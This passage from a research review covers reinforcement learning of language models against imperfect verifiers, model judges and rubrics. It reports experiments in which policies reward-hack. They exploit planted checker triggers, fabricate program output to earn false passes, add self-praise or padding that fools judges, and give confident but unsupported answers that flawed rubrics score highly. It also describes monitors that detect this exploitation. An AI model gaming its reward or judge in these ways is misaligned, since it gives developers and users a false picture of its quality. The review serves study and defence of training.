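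Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test suites as a perfect verifier and flipped verdicts at random, independently for each response, at rates fixed throughout each run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table gives the average over five runs after 1,410 training steps.

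| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction when J is 0, as predicted, and the gains shrink roughly in proportion to J. Training with a J of 0.7 gained 5.8 points, or 73 percent of the 8.0 points that clean training gained. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up, and the researchers leave that question open.

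In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this to its analysis of late training, but that analysis instead predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives. The formula for the advantage gap explains the result better. On a prompt that the policy solves 13 percent of the time, the gap is about 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Passes are rare when the verifier makes only false negatives, so σ is small and each pass gets a larger advantage. Groups of eight, the size used here, reduce this benefit because about 73 percent of them would contain no pass in that case and so provide no learning signal.

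In the last row, the policy lost nearly all of its ability, although a J of −0.1 should make it worse only slowly. Rad and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote longer responses as it got worse, and that these hit the length limit and automatically scored 0. That would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

### The same J, different results

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a policy can tolerate far more noise than these results suggest. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO. They reversed the reward of every response to a random 40 percent of the questions, so that wrong answers got 1 and right answers got 0, which gives a J of 0.2. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent for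 training with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, J was 0 and training failed.

The sign of J predicts both outcomes, but its size does not predict how fast the model learns. With a J of 0.2, training should have been several times slower, yet accuracy levelled off within 150 steps. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, did worse than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

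Lv and colleagues suggest that a response with a wrong answer may still contain useful reasoning, and that a capable model benefits when training reinforces that reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the policy for using phrases such as "first I need to", at 0.025 per phrase up to a maximum of 1. Its accuracy on MATH-500 reached 70.21 percent, then fell because the policy re-examined its work so many times that it ran out of room to answer. The experiment supports their explanation, since the reward contained no information about which answers were right. It also suggests that the training mostly brought out skills the model already had. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds that tolerance for bad rewards depends on how well the model already handles the type of task.

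Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied what happens when errors affect several responses together. They trained policies on 374 short Python problems from a collection called MBPP, each with three tests, and rewarded each response for the share of tests it passed. When they reversed every result for a prompt, each response received the exact opposite of its correct advantage. If this happens with probability p, a response with a correct advantage of A has an expected advantage of

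$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1 - 2p)A$$

The factor 1 − 2p equals J here, because the false-positive and false-negative rates are both p. With 20 percent of groups reversed, Qwen3-8B scored within 1 point of its clean-training result on held-out problems, and with 30 percent it scored 2.0 points below that result. These figures are averages over a few runs, and the data at 20 percent are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 40 percent, the score dropped substantially.

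Errors in individual responses did more damage. The table gives each policy's best score on held-out problems when the researchers reversed 10 percent of the results in four different ways. J is 0.8 in every row except the first.

| Results reversed together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a prompt | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every response | 0.893 | 0.891 |
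| All tests, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. They reversed the rewards for whole questions because they thought errors in individual responses would only slow training. Most of the rows come from one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but both policies show the same pattern.

A likely reason involves groups where every response is right, which should teach the policy nothing. If the verifier reverses all the rewards in such a group together, they stay equal. But if it reverses each reward separately with a probability of 10 percent, a group of eight right answers has a 57 percent chance of at least one false rejection. If there is exactly one, the rejected response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. These mistaken updates cancel out on average, but they make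 a short training run erratic, and they become more common as the policy improves.

### A rare wrong answer that always passes

All of these experiments used random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error depends on something else in the prompt or response, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to write responses that cause systematic errors, which it can't do with random ones.

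In a made-up example, suppose half of a policy's responses are correct, and the verifier passes 90 percent of them. Another 49 percent are wrong in ordinary ways, and the verifier passes 10 percent of those. The last 1 percent are wrong in a particular way that the verifier always passes. The overall false-positive rate is (0.049 + 0.01) / 0.5 = 0.118, so J is 0.9 − 0.118 = 0.782. By that measure, this verifier is better than the one with a J of 0.7 that worked well on Python problems.

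But the rare wrong responses have the highest expected reward, 1.0. Their advantage is about +0.98, compared with +0.78 for correct responses and −0.82 for ordinary wrong ones. The table shows what happens under a simple rule in which each kind of response becomes more or less common according to how far its expected reward is above or below the average. The units of training are arbitrary.

| Training | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Always passes | J | Average reward |
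|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 87% | 0% | 13% | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 48% | 0% | 52% | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 11% | 0% | 89% | −0.10 | 0.99 |

At first, training works as Rad and colleagues would predict. Ordinary wrong responses disappear and accuracy rises to 95 percent. But J is an average over the wrong responses that the policy currently gives, and nearly all the remaining ones are the kind that always passes. The false-positive rate approaches 1, J falls below 0, and correct responses start to become less common. A developer who watched only the average reward would see steady improvement throughout.

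In this simple model, a kind of wrong response can overtake correct ones only if the verifier passes it at a higher rate. This makes false negatives more dangerous than they appear when errors are random. If the verifier passed only 60 percent of correct responses, a kind of wrong response that it passed 70 percent of the time could overtake them.

In practice, chance could eliminate the rare responses before they take over, because a policy that writes 16 responses to a prompt would include one of them only about 15 percent of the time. So it matters how often the policy already writes the kind of response that the verifier wrongly passes.

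### What happened when researchers planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this directly. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer, and planted specific errors in the checker. They used a variant of GRPO with four responses per question and trained for up to 500 steps. Before training, the models answered about 21 and 16 percent of questions correctly. The table shows their accuracy on new questions after training.

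| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common formula style | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

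Training with a checker that randomly passed half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. Qwen lost its ability to do the task when the checker instead passed everything that contained "python", even though the word was rare at first and the initial false-positive rate was very low. J measured before training would have wrongly ranked the second checker above the first.

The two keywords had different effects because the policy wrote different kinds of response to include them. It earned the reward for "Certainly" by opening with that word, and then usually solved the problem correctly. Soon almost every response passed, whether right or wrong, so all the rewards in a group were equal and learning stopped. It earned the reward for "python" by writing something that looked like a program and making up the output, since it couldn't run code. Training reinforced this habit,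 and the policy stopped writing out the reasoning that had led to right answers.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the rest. The researchers then trained about 60 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger.

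| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding phrases that accompany good working led to a plateau. "Reason step by" and "Let me verify" both came with bad responses, but "Reason step by" was more common, and the policy eventually repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" did almost no harm because the policy learned to solve the problems without it. With four responses per question, a phrase that occurs in 5.9 percent of responses appears in about 22 percent of groups, while one that occurs in 12.8 percent appears in about 42 percent. Correct answers may have spread before the policy had received much reward for the rarer phrase.

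This makes the same verifier safe for one policy and harmful for another. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule had no effect on it. But a verifier that passed nearly right answers made that model collapse in most settings, whereas the two base models had only stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already get close to the right answer, so passing nearly right answers gave it little reason to get closer.

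Reducing the checker's errors didn't always help. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below. Accepting only those on one side roughly halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. This was probably because the new rule pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

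A very high false-negative rate did surprisingly little damage. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included almost every right answer. J was close to 0, so the theory for random errors predicts almost no learning. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic. False negatives can still stop progress if the policy can't avoid them, for example if a verifier rejects every answer on a particular subject.

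The policy also learns to exploit a trigger only if the trigger reliably earns a false reward. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a clean checker. Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step prevented most of the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

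### Errors that training does not exploit

These experiments planted artificial triggers in simple arithmetic, and a real verifier's mistakes may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied weak tests already present in a collection of Python problems. It reports that those tests inflated the reward during training by about 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps, perhaps because the policy hadn't found a habit that earned false passes across many problems.

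A policy also can't deliberately cause errors in an answer key, because it doesn't choose which questions have a wrong key, but these errors can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10 percent of them lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average across five mathematics benchmarks, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. A mathematical correction for noisy rewards did not help, even with the true error rates. Xin points out that such corrections need only the rates, whereas the effect of a systematic error depends on its pattern.

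Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and reached a similar conclusion. Random errors mostly slow learning. Exploitable errors, which the policy can learn to cause, lead to plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that it can't cause do limited or gradual damage. Accounting for the kind of error resolves many apparent contradictions between studies. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. There is also no theory of exploitable errors comparable to Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors.

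### What this means for model judges

A model judge reads the response, so its errors depend on the response's content and style. A low J on sample responses is enough to rule a judge out, but a high J doesn't make it safe. A developer would learn more by finding the kinds of bad response that the judge passes most often and comparing their pass rates with that of good responses.

In a rubric, a judge's errors can also distort the reward without any exploitation. Suppose the errors on each criterion are random, but some criteria are harder to judge than others. If f_j is the chance that the judge credits criterion j when the response fails it, and J_j is Youden's index for that criterion, the expected reward is

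$$E[\hat{r}] = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(f_j + J_j\,c_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The f_j terms are the same for every response to a prompt, so GRPO removes them when it subtracts the mean. Each criterion then has an effective weight of w_j × J_j instead of w_j. In the bicarbonate example, explaining the partial correction had a weight of 0.7 and remarking on severity had 0.3. If J were 0.4 for the explanation, which is hard to judge, and 0.95 for the remark, which is easy, their effective weights would be 0.280 and 0.285. The policy would gain slightly more reward from the optional remark than from the important explanation.

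Experiments with real models as graders suggest that the quality of the grader matters a lot. Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. Qwen3-8B scored 0.487 before training. Its best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The two verifiers differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made, and each was used in only one training run, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the gap in scores.

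Lv and colleagues found some tolerance on open-ended questions, where they used learned reward models instead of an exact check. They trained the same policy with reward models that identified the more helpful of two responses 85, 75 or 65 percent of the time, then had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85 percent model beat the one trained with the 75 percent model by only 4 percentage points, but beat the one trained with the 65 percent model by about 25 points. The least accurate model also tended to give scores close to 0.5, which made good and bad responses harder to tell apart, so accuracy alone may not explain the drop.

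## What do models learn to exploit in judges and rubrics?

A policy that trains against a fallible reward often improves at first, then gets worse while its measured reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It can happen in rubric training because the judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or because the rubric may omit something that matters. In the second case, even a perfect judge would reward the wrong responses.

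### How the measured and true rewards come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before rubric rewards were common. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices between pairs of responses, then optimized against the smaller models.

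They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged but draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the results had moved from the original policy's responses, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R follows

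$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α reflects the early gain and β reflects how quickly further optimization erodes it.

In both formulas, the true reward rises to a peak and then falls. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. Reaching that point takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Drawing 60,000 responses lowers the true reward to 1.16, even though the chosen response has a higher measured score. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

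Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the measured score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking responses with higher scores would always raise the true reward on average, though by less than the increase in score. Unless the noise has an unusual distribution, the fall probably comes from errors that depend on the response, which a policy can exploit. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A larger policy did not make it worse; the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

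Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much the amount of training data helps. They derive an approximate upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K above about log(pM) doesn't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand to a million raises it by only 41 percent. The predicted form closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward.

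These formulas describe reward models trained on comparisons, so they don't apply directly to a general-purpose model that reads a rubric. But the same rise and fall of the true reward also appears in rubric training.

### A judge that credits unmet criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a team at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. They chose these two from the candidate judges they had compared, and the strong one costs substantially more to run.

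The three reference models from that comparison formed a panel that scored the same responses against the same rubrics but did not influence training. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's therefore comes from how the models apply the rubric, not from faults in the rubric.

To see what the policy was learning, the researchers tested it on 300 prompts every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models reject:

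$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}(t)\,U_{i,k}(t)}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}(t)}$$

For criterion k of prompt i, w is the weight, N is 1 if the credit is new at checkpoint t, and U is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. Requiring unanimity makes this a cautious estimate, because a false credit doesn't count if even one panel model also grants it.

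With the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. With the weak judge, it rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, so a growing share of what that judge rewarded was not improvement. This could have happened because the policy produced more false credits at each step, or because genuine improvements became rarer while false credits continued at the same pace.

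On HealthBench, a different model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 percent to 29.3 percent at step 200, then slipped to 27.7 percent by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a 25 percent loss, but its listed scores give 19 percent.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 percent at step 350 and was still at 31.6 percent at step 450. The later part of training with the weak judge was therefore wasted, but the policy still ended up better than it started.

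Larger policies also exploited the weak judge. When the researchers repeated the medical run with that judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. They did not test the larger policies in science or with the strong judge, and they ran each configuration only once, so small differences between runs could be due to chance.

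### Three recurring mistakes

The researchers collected 53,447 false credits across the four main runs. GPT-5.4 explained each one in a single sentence, without mentioning the subject matter, and the researchers grouped the explanations into three types. The table illustrates each type with an invented criterion for the bicarbonate question.

| Judge's mistake | Criterion | What the response says | Share of false credits |
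|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | Gives the starting dose and says when to repeat the blood test | Gives only the dose | 36.0% |
| Treats something implied as stated | Warns that correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous | "Give the infusion over four hours" | 34.6% |
| Matches the topic instead of the claim | States that potassium may fall | "Monitor the patient's electrolytes" | 29.4% |

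The first type was still the most common, even though the judge's instructions said to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The researchers conclude that the mistakes reflect a basic difficulty in checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. That fits the data, but a model sorted the errors, and its biases could make the proportions look more alike than they are.

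All three mistakes favour responses that sound as if they cover the subject. *MetaRubric* calls an extreme form "vacuous credit", in which the judge credits a criterion although the response entirely lacks the required information or action. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still credits it with meeting the criterion.

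The researchers tested how much the required content mattered to the judge. They took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 percent of the edited responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and left the required content, the two judges credited 93.1 and 95.0 percent. The share credited was only 11 points lower without the required content than without the general statements for GPT-4o-mini, and 25 points lower for GPT-5.4-mini. These shares may overstate the problem for typical responses, because the test used only responses that had already earned the credit.

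When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with either judge, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. This is worse than the plateau in the Scale AI experiments, though again each result comes from a single run. A model can still make some progress when its judge gives false credit. In the same paper, ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench conversations from 4.2 to 7.2 percent.

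The deletion test shows that the reward often fails to penalize leaving the content out. It doesn't show a policy converging on empty responses that its judge passes, though this has happened in other experiments.

### Which biases a policy finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time. An ordinary judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. Because the researchers recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the policy started to pursue the bonus at the expense of quality.

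The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover in time.

The researchers compared the point at which exploitation started with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. This ratio is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor response has it. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor responses.

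| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the policy exploited features sooner when they were more common in good responses. This is probably because training reinforces everything about a good response, including incidental features, so these spread before the bonus has much effect. Six runs with one small policy can't establish a general rule, but the pattern is a reason to worry about biases towards thoroughness or a professional tone, because both often accompany good work.

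The policy exploited a feature faster, once it had found it, when the feature was easier to produce. When asked, Qwen3-4B could add the words, blessings or self-praise at least 95 percent of the time, but it could produce the format only 66 percent of the time. Exploitation of the format bonus grew much more slowly, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up.

Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage on both datasets' own benchmarks. Training with the ordinary judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas adding the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A benchmark that relies on a model judge may not show such damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of responses, the VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 when trained with the self-praise bonus and 8.5 without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favored the policy's new habits.

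### Knowing when to stop

A developer could limit the damage by stopping training when real improvement ends, but the training reward doesn't show when that happens. In all four Scale AI runs, that reward peaked at or very near the end of training. Using the reference panel to decide when to stop requires three expensive verdicts for every criterion at every checkpoint.

The team proposes a cheaper signal that requires only the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and let it write ten responses to each test prompt. They then calculated how probable the policy finds each of those responses with the rubric and without it. The "self-internalization gap" is the average difference

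$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability of each token, a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, because the responses are less likely without the rubric that prompted them. As it approaches zero, the policy is learning to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

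In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or widened again in mid-training, and with the strong judge it kept closing to the end. Stopping training on this signal would have saved about half of the training but preserved little quality, since the panel's score in the medical run with the weak judge fell only from 0.379 to 0.360 after its peak.

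The signal probably works because the policy can already meet many of the criteria when they are in its prompt. Before any training, the medical policy scored 0.75 on the panel's scale with the rubric in its prompt. Its best score without the rubric, after training, was about half that. But the signal measures progress towards responses that satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect when the rubric itself rewards the wrong thing.

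Wang and colleagues instead had an AI agent read the training logs and compare early responses with late ones. The agent found the start of exploitation in all six runs without access to the separate bonus scores. Its best version missed the researchers' reference intervals by 11 steps in total. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation failed to detect exploitation in three of the six runs. Each run contained only one planted bias, and real judges' biases may be harder to tell apart.

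### A rubric that omits what matters

The second cause of overoptimization remained even with better judging. For the medical run with the strong judge, the Scale AI team had the three panel models compare the trained policy's responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without them it preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent.

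In the comparison without rubrics, the models rated each response from 1 to 7 on five general qualities and overall. The table shows their average ratings.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's responses were more complete but worse in every other respect. In the medical runs, the overall rating fell roughly twice as far with the weak judge as with the strong one. Even in the most favourable case, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without rubrics.

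Calling this reward hacking assumes that the verdict without a rubric is closer to what people want. The comparison was not neutral, because its instructions named conciseness as a quality and asked the models to pay special attention to false claims. The scale for factual correctness also counted total errors, so a response three times as long with the same proportion of errors would get a lower rating. No physicians compared the responses, but human experts in the study by Goel and colleagues noticed a similar trade-off, with training making research plans more thorough but less feasible.

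### Rewarding what a response includes

The Scale AI team attributes this to rubrics mostly rewarding added content. They had a model classify 12,956 rubric items from the 500 medical prompts. Items that require the response to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a stylistic feature, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while items that require it to avoid errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in a good answer but can't list every way an answer could be misleading or padded.

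Suppose a rubric has ten items of equal weight. Nine each require a different fact, and the tenth requires the response to contain no false statements. A short response with three of the facts and no errors scores 4 out of 10. A long response with six of the facts and one false statement scores 6 out of 10. GRPO would therefore favour the longer response even if the judge made no mistakes.

Training changed the policy as this explanation predicts. The share of "include" items that its responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of "avoid" items fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the researchers followed individual prompts through training, responses that met more "include" items were usually longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false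 claims (0.20). But the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many "include" items a response met, so the added errors seem to come from making more claims.

This evidence is correlational. Length, the number of claims and the number of items met all grew during the same training, and the researchers never trained a policy on rubrics with a different balance. The policy might have become just as wordy if the "avoid" items had carried half the weight, perhaps because judges miss errors more easily in long responses. On HealthBench prompts, where "avoid" items carry 22.5 percent of the weight, the models judging without rubrics still preferred the original model, but on only about 57 percent of the prompts with a clear winner. That is consistent with the explanation, but it was the same policy, so the result doesn't show what training on those rubrics would do. The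 researchers suggest changing the weights or adding specific penalties next.

### Rubrics for questions that have no supported answer

A rubric can also require something that an honest response should not include. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied documents don't support. The honest response is to explain why they don't support it. Each task has a "certificate" that lists what an honest answer must say and what it must not claim. A model writes the rubric without access to this certificate.

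One task is to give a single, definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain evidence for hospital patients, so they support no such number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the lack of trials as proof of no effect, so one item gave full marks for answering 0.0 percent. A dishonest answer of 0.0 percent scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The judge had followed the rubric, so a better judge would not have helped.

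The researchers measured how often this happens by having Claude Opus read each rubric and write an answer designed to score well. A rubric counted as exploited if that answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as an honest one. On 150 tasks, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8 percent for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26 percent for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics often failed on them, it ranged from 36 to 98 percent. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so someone who knew what the evidence supported could write an adequate rubric.

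The rubrics were exploitable only partly because the instructions didn't mention honesty. When the researchers asked three models to make sure their rubrics rewarded faithful use of the evidence, the rates on the hard tasks fell from 36–67 percent to 22–49 percent. Chance also played a large part. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and for 27 tasks, some of the six were exploitable and others were not.

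Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, and their attacker could read the rubric, which a policy in training usually can't. The rates therefore show how often a false answer could earn a high reward, not how often a policy would learn to give one during training. But if many rubrics give more credit for a definite answer than for admitting that the evidence is insufficient, training would reinforce definite answers across those prompts, and a policy could learn the habit without reading any rubric.

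The rates also depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer violates the certificate. When only that model changed, the exploitation rate on one set of 45 rubrics and answers was 33.3 percent with Claude Opus 5, 66.7 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two stricter models flagged every answer that Claude flagged, but all three used the same certificates, so their agreement doesn't prove those verdicts right. An audit also found that some of the supposedly honest answers used for comparison left out things their certificates required.

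## Can better judges or better rubrics repair the reward?

Researchers have tried to repair both judges that give false credit and rubrics that reward the wrong things. A judge that agrees more often with a reference doesn't always train a better policy, although making the judge more accurate is the most obvious repair.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this with real judges instead of planted errors. They screened 52 models on medical answers and chose 12 as judges for training Qwen3 policies with GRPO. Policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on HealthBench, and the largest also trained on legal and financial questions from PRBench, which has expert-written rubrics. The study measured each training judge's accuracy against the verdicts of three expensive reference judges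 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5), which also scored the trained policies.

The table shows results for seven of the judges on the harder HealthBench questions. F1 measures agreement with the reference judges on which criteria a response meets. A dash marks an unavailable result.

| Training judge | F1 | Score, 8B policy | Score, 4B policy | Score, 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
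| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2-24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

LFM2-24B was a very weak judge. Its accuracy, precision and recall imply a Youden's index of only about 0.08, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Training with it made the two smaller policies worse on these questions, although the largest still improved a little. The smallest policy's answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one.

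Among the other judges, F1 was a poor guide to how well the trained policies would perform. Gemma 4 26B trained better policies than GPT-OSS-20B, although its F1 was slightly lower. Qwen3-8B had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B and nearly the same Youden's index (about 0.55 compared with 0.58), yet every policy trained with it ended below its starting score. Self-grading cannot fully explain this collapse, because it happened to the two smaller policies as well as the 8B policy, which was graded by a copy of its original self. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause. Qwen3-8B failed to return a verdict on 8.2 percent of criteria in the screening test, which may have contributed.

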